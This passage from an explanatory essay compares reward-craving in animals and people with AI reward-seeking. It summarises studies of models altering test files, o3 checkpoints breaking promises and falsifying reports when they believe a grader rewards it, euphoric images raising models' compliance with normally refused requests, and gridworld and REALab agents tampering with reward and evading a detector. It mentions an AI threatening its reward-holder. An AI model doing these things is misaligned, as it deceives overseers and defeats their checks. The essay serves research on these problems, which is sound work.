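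| Age of monkey | Robberies that succeeded | Exchanges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile | 39% | 72% |
| Subadult | 62% | 89% |
| Adult | 69% | 92% |

The older monkeys had also learned what people value. Staff offered food for almost every stolen phone, camera or wallet, but for only 8% of empty containers. When researchers offered adults a choice between objects such as a hat and a phone, they took the more valuable one 70 times out of 80, while juveniles chose almost at random. Adults holding something valuable waited for more food and more often rejected the kind they liked least. The staff still control the food, but the monkeys take something the staff will trade food to get back. An AI system that threatened to damage the property of whoever controls its reward would be using the same method.

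### Access, skill and the missing experiment

Access and skill both make an agent more likely to succeed in seizing the reward. Kwiatkowski could reach the syringes and knew how to make a refilled one look untouched. The monkeys seem to become skilled through years of practice, which is possible because a failed robbery does them very little harm. The agent in the earlier model loses everything after one failure, so it can't practise. A holder who merely takes back the stolen goods, or trades for them, gives the thief more practice.

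In the chambers that Singer and colleagues used, the cocaine pump sat outside a soundproofed box. The rats could solve the puzzle, but they couldn't reach the pump or learn how to take it over, however resourceful their craving made them. The fact that no rat took over its supply is therefore very weak evidence that a craving animal wouldn't try.

In a better experiment, researchers would give animals a forbidden short cut to the drug and vary both how well they guarded it and how much the animals craved the drug. If the earlier model is right, stronger craving should make animals avoid a well-guarded short cut, where a failed attempt would end their supply, and go directly to a poorly guarded one.

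## Steep discounting and paid abstinence in people with addictions

The crack and methamphetamine users in Hart's studies all gave up a dose for $20, although they had to wait weeks for the money. That is surprising, because most research finds that people with addictions are unusually impatient. If they are, a reward holder might direct them with small, immediate rewards. But people's impatience doesn't follow the constant discount factor used in the earlier models, and the difference affects how far a holder can rely on their promises.

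### How preferences reverse

With a constant discount factor, every day of delay removes the same share of a reward's value. The choices of people and animals usually fit a hyperbolic curve better. Its formula is the one from the earlier comparison of language models with people:

V = A/(1 + kD).

Here A is the reward, D is the delay and V is the reward's present value. A higher k again means more impatience, and the reward loses half its value when the delay reaches 1/k. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999) found in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking* that this curve fitted better than one with a constant discount factor in 74 of 89 comparisons.

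If k is 0.1 per day, delaying a reward from today until tomorrow reduces its value by 9%, but delaying it from day 30 until day 31 reduces its value by only about 2%. Suppose someone with this k can choose between $50 on a certain day and $100 fifteen days later. The table shows what each sum is worth to them as the day approaches, and what it would be worth to someone with a constant discount factor of 0.95 per day.

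| Days until the $50 is due | $50, hyperbolic | $100, hyperbolic | $50, constant | $100, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $12.50 | $18.18 | $10.73 | $9.94 |
| 5 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $38.69 | $35.85 |
| 0 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $50.00 | $46.33 |

A month ahead, the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait for the $100. With five days to go they are indifferent, and on the day they take the $50. The constant discounter prefers the $50 throughout. With a discount factor of 0.96 they would prefer the $100 throughout, but no constant factor makes their preference change as the day approaches.

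MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011), in *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior*, connect this reversal with people who vow each morning never to use a drug again, then use it when they get the chance. Hyperbolic discounting offers an alternative to the common argument, described by Heyman (2017), that such relapses must be compulsive because nobody would willingly choose what they know to be worse. In this explanation, the person wants to abstain in the morning and wants the drug in the evening, and each time does what they want most.

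A hyperbolic discounter might therefore sincerely agree, a month in advance, to leave an unguarded supply alone, but still take it when the time came. The holder would learn little about how this person would respond to a near temptation by asking about distant ones.

### Why people bind themselves in advance

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) thinks that all organisms are born with hyperbolic discount curves, and so form temporary preferences for inferior rewards that are close at hand. People who foresee such a change of mind have a reason to prevent it. Viewed a month ahead, the $100 in the example is worth $5.68 more than the $50, so the person should be willing to pay up to that much to have the $50 option removed. Some people who want to stop drinking similarly take disulfiram, a medicine that makes alcohol cause sickness. People who discount at a constant rate have no use for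 such a device, because their preferences don't reverse as a reward gets closer.

The woman with the brain stimulator fits this pattern. She begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. So an agent that discounts hyperbolically may want somebody else to hold its reward. That would help the holder, provided the agent commits while the reward is still some way off and can't undo the arrangement later.

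People can also bind themselves without a device, by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose a person faces the choice between $50 and $100 today and again in 30 and 60 days. If they consider only today's choice, they prefer the $50, because the delayed $100 is worth only $40 to them now. But if they expect to choose the same way all three times, the smaller sums are worth a total of $69.64 to them now and the larger ones $69.95, so they slightly prefer to wait.

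Ainslie gives a related explanation of why people rarely cheat at solitaire, although nobody would stop them. They soon learn that cheating makes the game uninteresting. When a reward depends on an appetite that builds up slowly, taking it freely spoils it, so the agent has its own reason to hold back. This probably offers little protection for rewards like brain stimulation, since Olds's rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus kept pressing for stimulation for 26 hours without losing interest.

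### How much more steeply people with addictions discount

In 1997 Gregory Madden and his colleagues compared opioid-dependent people with others of similar age, gender, education and IQ, using only imaginary rewards. Everyone chose between $1,000 after a delay and a smaller sum immediately, and the researchers adjusted the smaller sum until the two seemed equally good. The opioid-dependent group discounted the delayed money more steeply than the others did, and discounted delayed heroin even more steeply than money.

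Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, gave 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 controls a one-in-six chance of actually receiving a reward they had chosen. The delayed rewards ranged from $25 to $85, with delays of a week to six months. The heroin users' discount rate, k, averaged about 0.025 per day, roughly twice the controls' 0.013. At those rates, $80 due in 180 days is worth about $15 today to a typical heroin user and $24 to a typical control.

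These values of k apply only to sums of about that size, because people discount larger sums less steeply. At k = 0.025, a reward loses half its value when delayed by 40 days. In a later experiment with opioid-dependent patients, $1,000 lost half its value only when delayed by more than a year.

MacKillop and colleagues combined 64 comparisons of discounting in people with addictions and controls, covering about 56,000 people. They measured the gap between the groups as d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Across all the comparisons, d was only 0.15, but a few very large surveys that asked just one or a few questions dominated that result. Without those surveys, d rose to 0.58, and it was 0.61 in studies of people with clinical disorders. If discounting follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.58 means that a randomly chosen person with an addiction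 would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 66% of the time. That figure would be 50% if the groups did not differ, so they overlap a great deal.

Later work also finds a real but modest difference. The meta-analysis *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (2017) found a correlation of only 0.14 between discounting and the severity of addiction or amount of drug use. Among 1,388 adults in *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator*, those with tobacco, cannabis or other drug problems discounted a little more steeply than the rest, but those who misused alcohol did not. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, only the opioid-dependent group differed significantly from healthy controls. So a holder who knew only that someone had an addiction couldn't safely assume they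 were impatient.

### Cause or consequence

Impatient people may be more likely to become addicted, since a drug's pleasures come quickly and its harms come later. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* found that children of parents with substance use disorders discount more steeply than other children (d = 0.32), which suggests that the trait can come before the addiction. However, that figure comes from only four studies, and a difficult childhood could cause both steep discounting and addiction.

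Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, found that people with gambling disorder discount delayed rewards much more steeply than controls (d = 0.82). Gambling involves no drug, so drug damage can't be the only reason for steep discounting, although many gamblers also smoke or drink heavily.

Other results suggest that drug use itself makes people more impatient. Bickel and colleagues found that ex-smokers discounted money no more steeply than people who had never smoked. Their patience may have recovered after they quit, or more patient smokers may have been more likely to quit. In *Neurocognitive Impulsivity in Opiate Users at Different Lengths of Abstinence*, people who had been abstinent for longer were no more patient than those who had stopped recently. That counts against a steady recovery, but the study compared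 different people at one time and did not track the same people as they stayed abstinent.

A better test is to change people's discounting and see whether their drug use changes. Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, review experiments in which vividly imagining events in their own future made people discount less steeply and use fewer drugs. This is the best sign that steep discounting is partly a cause of drug use, but imagining the future might also reduce drug use in other ways, such as by improving mood. Discounting and drug use probably influence each other. Díaz-López, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Contribution of Drug Classes to Impulsive Behaviors in Patients*, still call for studies that follow people over time to settle the question.

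### Paying for clean tests

If $15 today is worth as much to a heroin user as $80 in six months, whoever holds the reward can get the same influence for less than a fifth of the money by paying today. Contingency management uses this by promptly paying people with addictions for verified abstinence. *Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Contingency Management for Patients* suggests that it may suit steep discounters because its rewards arrive about as quickly as a drug's, while the benefits of a sober life take much longer.

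Stephen Higgins and his colleagues at the University of Vermont developed the best-known version of paid abstinence in the early 1990s, for people dependent on cocaine. Patients gave urine samples three times a week for 12 weeks. The first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, each further clean sample in a row earned $1.25 more than the one before, and every three in a row earned a $10 bonus. A patient who stayed clean throughout would earn $997.50. Patients could exchange the vouchers for goods but not for cash, which made it harder to spend them on cocaine.

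The rising payments also meant that patients who used cocaine would soon lose money. After 24 clean samples, the next clean one was worth $32.50. If that next sample contained cocaine, the patient got nothing for it, and the following clean sample earned only $2.50.

In a trial published in 1994, Higgins's team gave 40 patients the same counselling and randomly chose half to receive vouchers as well. In the voucher group, 75% completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The voucher group's longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged nearly 12 weeks, compared with six for the others. The trial was small, but many larger ones have followed. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* reports that payments increased abstinence from stimulants in 18 of 22 studies, with an overall effect size (d) of 0.70.

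The evidence on illicit opioids is less consistent. The same review found a d of 0.58, but *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* (Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues, 2017) found no good evidence that payments reduced illicit opiate use, although they worked for cocaine and tobacco.

Larger and faster payments generally work better. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* cites research in which abstinence increased with the value of the payments. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* describes a meta-analysis of 30 studies of methadone patients in which immediate rewards had a stronger effect. Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in their patients and rules, so they are weaker evidence than a trial that varied only the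 speed of payment.

Paying people to abstain does not always work. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity in Individual Characteristics and Motivation to Quit Heroin*, MacGregor, Weaver and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from a trial of 552 heroin users starting treatment at 33 English clinics. Some clinics paid patients for attending weekly appointments on time. Others paid for attendance and, after an initial period, also required a clean test. Paying for attendance increased abstinence from heroin, but paying for clean tests did not. The trial's researchers suspected that this was because the payments were fixed and the tests were weekly, since American schemes usually raise the payments over time and test more often.

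Better attendance may explain part of this result. The researchers counted a missed test as positive, so paying people to attend could have raised the abstinence figures by bringing in patients who were already abstinent.

The payments for attendance clearly helped only two groups of patients, both with low dependence on alcohol and strong motivation to quit. The other groups were small, so payments may still work for patients like them. But the result suggests that payment works partly by supporting a wish the patient already has. Someone with no other reason to do what they're paid to do might be harder to direct.

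It also doesn't show whether steep discounters respond best to prompt payments. About 80% of the patients said they would choose £45 in three days over £70 in three months, which the researchers took as a sign of high impulsivity. But anyone with a k above about 0.006 per day would make the same choice, including the typical control in Kirby's experiment.

### When the payments stop

A holder who relies on payments needs to know whether the behaviour will last after the payments stop. In a trial that Higgins's team published in 2000, patients who received vouchers only for clean tests were abstinent more often during treatment and over the following year than patients who received vouchers whatever their tests showed. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes another trial in which 12 weeks of payments for cocaine abstinence had a benefit over an 18-month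 follow-up. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis that found abstinence more likely a year after contingency management than after other treatments.

Other studies found that the benefit disappeared. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes a trial of 70 homeless smokers. Those who were paid stayed abstinent for longer at first, but six months after the scheme ended they did no better than the rest. In an American trial that offered smokers up to $750, 14.7% of those offered money were abstinent after 12 months, compared with 5.0% of the others, but about 85% of those offered money were still smoking or had started again.

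Payments for abstinence therefore direct behaviour fairly well while they continue and somebody can verify the result. Any lasting benefit probably comes from other rewards that abstinence makes possible, such as a job or a better relationship with one's family, which don't depend on the holder. A holder who wanted work that the agent had no other reason to do couldn't count on such rewards to sustain it.

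### Swift and certain punishment

A holder can also try to make punishment prompt. People on probation often break its rules several times before anything happens, and then risk years in prison. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm of Honolulu started HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), which replaced this distant threat with a small, immediate one. He warned probationers in court that every violation would have consequences. They took frequent random drug tests, and anyone who failed one went to jail at once, usually for a few days.

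In 2009, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial with 493 probationers. Over a year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the others. So the prospect of years in prison did little to stop drug use under ordinary probation. But that threat was both distant and uncertain, and the trial can't show which mattered more.

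In 2016 Pamela Lattimore and her colleagues reported disappointing results from a replication with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The new programmes didn't significantly reduce arrests overall, although they did reduce arrests for drug offences. Ordinary probation may have been better in those places than in Honolulu, or Alm may have been unusually good at persuading people that he meant what he said. Either way, quick and certain punishment doesn't reliably reproduce Honolulu's results.

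Payment has a practical advantage over punishment because someone who expects to be paid for a clean test has a reason to turn up and take it. The threat of jail for a failed test gives people a reason to stay away, so the holder has to find and catch them. Both methods still depend on a test that is hard to cheat.

### What withholding the reward does

Whoever holds the reward might try to get more out of an agent by keeping it short of what it craves. *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002) tested how deprivation affects patience. Thirteen patients taking buprenorphine, an opioid medicine that prevents withdrawal, made hypothetical choices about money and heroin. They made the same choices two hours after a dose and five days after a large dose, when it had worn off and they felt mild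 withdrawal.

| Reward | Delay at which it lost half its value, after a dose | The same, in mild withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 62 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Heroin worth $1,000 | 21 weeks | 12 weeks |

A promise of $1,000 in a year was worth about $544 to these patients after a dose and $388 in withdrawal, according to the hyperbolic formula. Withdrawal made them less patient about both money and heroin. They discounted heroin two to three times as fast as money, which suggests they weren't thinking of the money just as a way to buy heroin, since they should then have discounted the two at about the same rate.

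Another 13 people started the experiment but didn't finish, so the results may describe only the most stable patients. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, found two larger studies that also linked opioid withdrawal to steeper discounting, but their participants only imagined being in withdrawal. For nicotine, the effect was small at most. In one experiment, pigeons chose the larger, later reward more often once their daily morphine stopped. Withdrawal may also make people want an immediate dose more without changing how they value delayed rewards in general.

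Suppose the patients' figures for heroin are roughly right, and a clinic offers someone a week's supply of heroin every week for a year, starting today. The person could instead steal a stock and lose their place at the clinic. If we add up the weekly supplies using the formula, the year's supply is worth as much to them as about 27 weeks' supply in hand when they have just had a dose, but only about 21 weeks' supply when they are in withdrawal. They would therefore be tempted to steal a 24-week stock only when in withdrawal. These numbers are an illustration, since people may not add up future rewards this way.

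Animals and people usually work harder for a drug when they have gone without it. Giordano and colleagues suggest that steeper discounting could help explain why people in withdrawal share needles or spend the rent on heroin, but they measured only hypothetical choices. Deprivation may therefore make an agent work harder for whoever holds the reward and also more willing to take reckless risks to get at the supply. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave deprived people both a way to earn the reward and a chance to steal it.

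## Whether trained AI systems want their reward

The people in those experiments already craved a drug before researchers measured their patience, but it isn't obvious that training an AI system with rewards makes it want them. Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't generally expect it to.

### Reward as a tool for changing the agent

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the reward usually goes to a training program, and the model itself never sees it. In a simple version, the program changes each of the model's internal numbers, θ, by

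α × (r − b) × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ.

Here π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to its action a in situation s, and the last term measures how changing θ would affect the logarithm of that probability. The reward is r, the average reward is b, and α sets the speed of learning. An action becomes more likely after an above-average reward and less likely after a below-average one.

Suppose a cleaning robot picks up rubbish with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ starts at 0, so the initial probability is 50%. If α is 1 and the robot earns 1 more than average for picking up some rubbish, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If it earns 2 more than average, the probability rises to 73%. In both cases the robot becomes more likely to pick up rubbish, but the calculation doesn't require it to represent or value reward.

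Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and here those computations are about rubbish. If the robot has never pressed the button that delivers its reward, training has never strengthened a wish to press it. If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it will already care about tidying up, and it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as someone might refuse to try heroin because they expect to like it.

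This argument seriously challenges the case for seizure, because most of the theorists who predict seizure define the agent as one that maximises its reward. But it depends on what the agent happens to try early in training. One reader of Turner's essay proposed a test in which an agent does a simple task on a grid, and then a machine elsewhere on the grid sets a pattern of buttons that determines the reward. The pattern matches the agent's performance 99% of the time and is random otherwise, so an agent that controlled the buttons could earn slightly more.

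The reader expected an ordinary trained agent to ignore the buttons if pressing them at random usually brought a very bad reward. He expected many agents that plan with a model of the world to learn to use the buttons anyway. Turner said he would make similar predictions, but they disagreed about Agent57, a DeepMind program built to explore thoroughly. The reader thought it would go for the buttons as soon as it worked out how. He compared it to salt-starved rats, which will seek out a salty taste they have only ever found disgusting.

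### An agent designed to want the button

Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right. He thinks Turner mostly had in mind training methods like the one above, which adjust behaviour directly, while Byrnes's argument is about planning agents like the one in his button scheme. Byrnes also claims only that a designer who follows the right steps can make a system want its reward button pressed, whereas Turner denies that every advanced AI system will inevitably want this.

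He agrees that advanced systems will almost certainly prefer to keep their present values, even when changing them would bring more reward. In Turner's example, this preference protects the robot's interest in rubbish. In Byrnes's recipe, the system learns to value button presses before it has any strong rival values, so the same preference would presumably protect its craving for them.

Language models also weaken Turner's argument, because they learn about reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins. A model solving a programming problem may reason about what the tests will check. If that reasoning leads to a higher score, training strengthens it, just as it strengthened the robot's interest in rubbish. Reasoning about the grader can also help on almost any task, whereas most other useful thoughts help on only a few. So the process Turner describes could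 itself produce a reward-seeker, although it doesn't have to.

Models can also develop an internal state that tracks how well they are doing. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Han and colleagues rewarded a small language model for reaching one kind of tile in a maze and penalised it for reaching another. Afterwards, the model's internal activity differed between the two outcomes along a single direction. Pushing the activity towards the penalised end of that direction made the model less confident in its answers and more likely to refuse requests, even in copies that had not been trained on the maze. Training had apparently connected the tiles to an existing internal representation of success and failure. But Williams points out that the training reward came from outside the model and could change it without any such state. The experiment also didn't test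 whether the model would act to bring about the state associated with reward.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model that wants a high score and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps to tell them apart, since a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Researchers could tell the model in its instructions that the grader rewards something unusual, but the model may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

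Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided these problems by changing what a model believes before testing it. They trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which described what its grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

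In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and the results were misleading. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style and users preferred the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

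R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A model that ignored both parties would score about 0 percentage points, and one that always followed the grader would score 100. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made the code better.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The version trained to please the grader scored 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about one style. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader. That explanation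 is plausible, but it means the method can miss whom a model was trained to please.

### How o3 changed during training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set any two of those other three against each other, the results changed little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have made them more responsive to every party.

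Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
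|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then concluded that the grader wouldn't pass an honest answer and made a promise it planned to break. A similar difference appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

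The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted the task finished didn't create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader wanted honesty removed most of it. This supports Mallen's prediction that whoever sets the reward can redirect a reward-seeker. But it doesn't show that redirection is quick or easy, because instilling each pair of beliefs about coding style took about 9,000 documents.

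### After a model has learned to cheat

Training that rewards cheating may strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals by having them choose between two ways of building lists in Python. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so the model had learned something broader than how to do that.

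In the other model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have mattered less to a model from another company. Redwood Research also noticed during training that Kimi K2.5 was slower to learn to seek reward and wrote about it less. So this kind of training may produce very different amounts of reward-seeking in different models.

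### Following the grader and wanting the reward

These results show that reward training can make a model act on its beliefs about its grader, even against its developers' wishes. But the model may not want reward for its own sake, since a model that tried to please the grader only to avoid being retrained, or to gain influence later, would score the same on this measure.

A less dramatic explanation is that the model treats whatever the grader checks as the definition of its task. A student who studies only what will be in the exam doesn't need to crave marks, and might lose interest in them once the course ends. The promise experiment makes this explanation less convincing, because the model sometimes recognised that its developers wanted something else. But the experiment measures only which of two disagreeing parties the model follows, not how much work it would do or how much risk it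 would take to get a reward.

The checkpoints also differ from the models people use, because companies normally add safety training before release. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training might only teach a reward-seeker that graders reward good behaviour in certain situations. They also cite some evidence from released models. Anthropic found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests the representation helped it score well, which is consistent with Turner's argument but doesn't follow from it.

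Reward-seeking also depends on the situation. A model might think about graders while programming and about the user's feelings in conversation. Even among programming tasks, the rise during o3's training was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Nearly all the tasks were short, and the evidence for the rise comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so failing to find reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the method didn't work.

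### Pictures made to be preferred

Researchers can also look for something a trained model strongly prefers, whether or not anyone used it as a reward in training. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety team led by Richard Ren describes making what it calls "euphorics". The team repeatedly asked a model which of two experiences it preferred, and adjusted an image to make the model choose it more often. The resulting images look like coloured noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby.

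*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that models ranked the images above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer. The images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the researchers had used only comparisons to adjust the images. The models' scores on standard tests of ability didn't fall noticeably.

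In the repeated-choice experiment, a model faced four options that looked identical. Each led to a different kind of image: euphoric images, appealing ordinary images, unappealing ordinary images, or images made to be disliked. The model had 100 rounds and could choose freely after trying each option once. A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25% of the time.

| Model | Share of choices that went to the euphoric option |
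|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that models exposed to euphorics became more willing, if promised further exposure, to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

### Craving or artefact

The Center for AI Safety calls this addiction-like behaviour. But the researchers made the images with a technique also used to fool image-recognition programs, in which many tiny changes to a picture make the program confidently misidentify it. The model may simply see an exceptionally cheerful picture, which could explain why it chooses the picture, rates itself as happier and writes more cheerfully, even if it has no craving. It might also treat the four options as a puzzle and work out which one is best.

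*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* notes that an image made for one model has little or no effect on another, whereas images that fool one recognition program often fool others. The guide takes this as a sign that euphorics act on something specific to each model's judgement, but they might equally exploit flaws specific to each model.

An artificial cause doesn't rule out craving, though. The current in Olds's experiments also bypassed the ordinary things that rats want, and the rats still crossed an electrified grid to get it. The shocks they endured are the evidence that they craved it. The repeated-choice experiment provides no such evidence, because every option took the model the same effort. Rats that worked much harder for heroin than for food still took more food when both required little work, so a preference between options that take equal effort is a poor measure of craving. A better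 test would steadily increase the effort needed to get the euphoric option, for example by requiring a longer task each time, and find out when the model gave up. Researchers could also stop supplying the images and see how long the model kept trying to get them.

Williams criticises the study for testing whether models leave conversations they rate badly, but not whether they act to get more of what they rate highly. The repeated-choice experiment looks like a test of this, although it used specially made images instead of ordinary conversations. He also doubts that the conversation results show feelings. Models more often used a button to end unpleasant conversations, but they may have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which would explain why they both ended those conversations and rated them badly.

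Experiments that change a model's internal activity give better evidence that preferences drive its choices. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activity that tracked how much it preferred each task. By pushing the activity along that direction, they could make Google's Gemma-3-27B choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. The same method failed on a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction from Gemma hardly changed its normal choices, so the direction is at most part of how Gemma chooses.

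A model might also be acting out a character. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether these systems express their own feelings or represent what a helpful assistant would feel. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, which fits the second possibility. The difference may not matter much to whoever holds the reward, because a model that consistently played a character desperate for more images might still obey whoever supplied them, and might also steal them.

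*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) suggests tests for deciding when to credit a model with a state that works like wellbeing. Several measures of the state should agree, and it should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. For euphorics, the measures agree fairly well. The evidence that the state predicts behaviour in other settings is weaker, because the choices and the compliance both come from experiments built around the images.

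If such preferences did turn out to work like cravings, a company that kept its model's workings secret might be the only possible supplier of the rewarding images, because making one requires access to those workings and images made for other models are of little use. But anyone who obtained a finished image could copy it. A model able to save files could keep an image and would then have less reason to work for another.

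## Experiments in which AI systems tamper with their reward

For about a decade, researchers have been giving AI systems chances to interfere with their own reward. The early systems found these chances by trial and error in small simulated worlds. Recent language models can read the code that scores them and often identify its purpose, so their behavior is better evidence of what capable agents would do.

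### Buckets and blocks

An early browser simulation put an idealised planning agent on a grid where ordinary rewards were worth 100. One square let it replace every later reward with about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the program could safely handle. An agent that maximises reward and foresees this will go to that square, so the simulation illustrates the theorists' argument more than it tests it.

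The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had to discover such opportunities themselves. In one world, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. It earns reward for the tomatoes that look watered, and they all look watered if it puts a bucket over its head. Everitt and colleagues would count this as tampering, since the agent feeds its reward program false information. Two standard learning algorithms learned to use the bucket. Reward rose whenever the agent stepped onto the bucket's square, so they could learn this without understanding what the bucket did.

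Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of these worlds without telling them the aim. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 13.3, but only 3.4 for tomatoes that were actually wet. Qwen3-235B-Instruct showed no such gap. The models may not have known that the bucket was a cheat. In a boat race, telling the Qwen model to complete laps raised its true score from −9 to 22, out of about 45, so much of its poor performance came from not knowing the task. Another model's good score seemed to show that it accepted interruption willingly, but it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect.

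Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models further, which widened the gap between the reward the models earned and the reward their designers intended. The gap grew because the models settled on the first strategy they found that earned reward. The training did not include the tomato world, so the result is evidence about hacking, not tampering.

In REALab, a three-dimensional simulation from DeepMind, an agent collected apples in a room that also contained pairs of blocks. The distance between the two blocks in a pair stored the feedback the agent would receive, so the agent could change its own score by moving them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test a remedy for this kind of tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

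Suppose a supervisor gives a reward of 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but pushing the block adds 5 to whatever the supervisor enters. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken receives 5 for pushing and 1 for picking up the apple, so it learns to push. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. If it pushes the block, it receives 6 when it asks about the apple and 5 when it asks about pushing. If it leaves the block alone, it receives 1 and 0. The feedback for the apple is 1 higher in both cases, so training favours picking up the apple.

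| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it had just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level. A version with a different learning algorithm did less well, at 12%.

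The agents that got approval for their latest action looked only one step ahead. They tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. This fits the earlier calculation that impatience deters tampering that takes a long time, but not tampering that can be done quickly. The detector did worse than the table suggests, because although it had caught ordinary agents almost every time, the agent that trained against it learned to tamper without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

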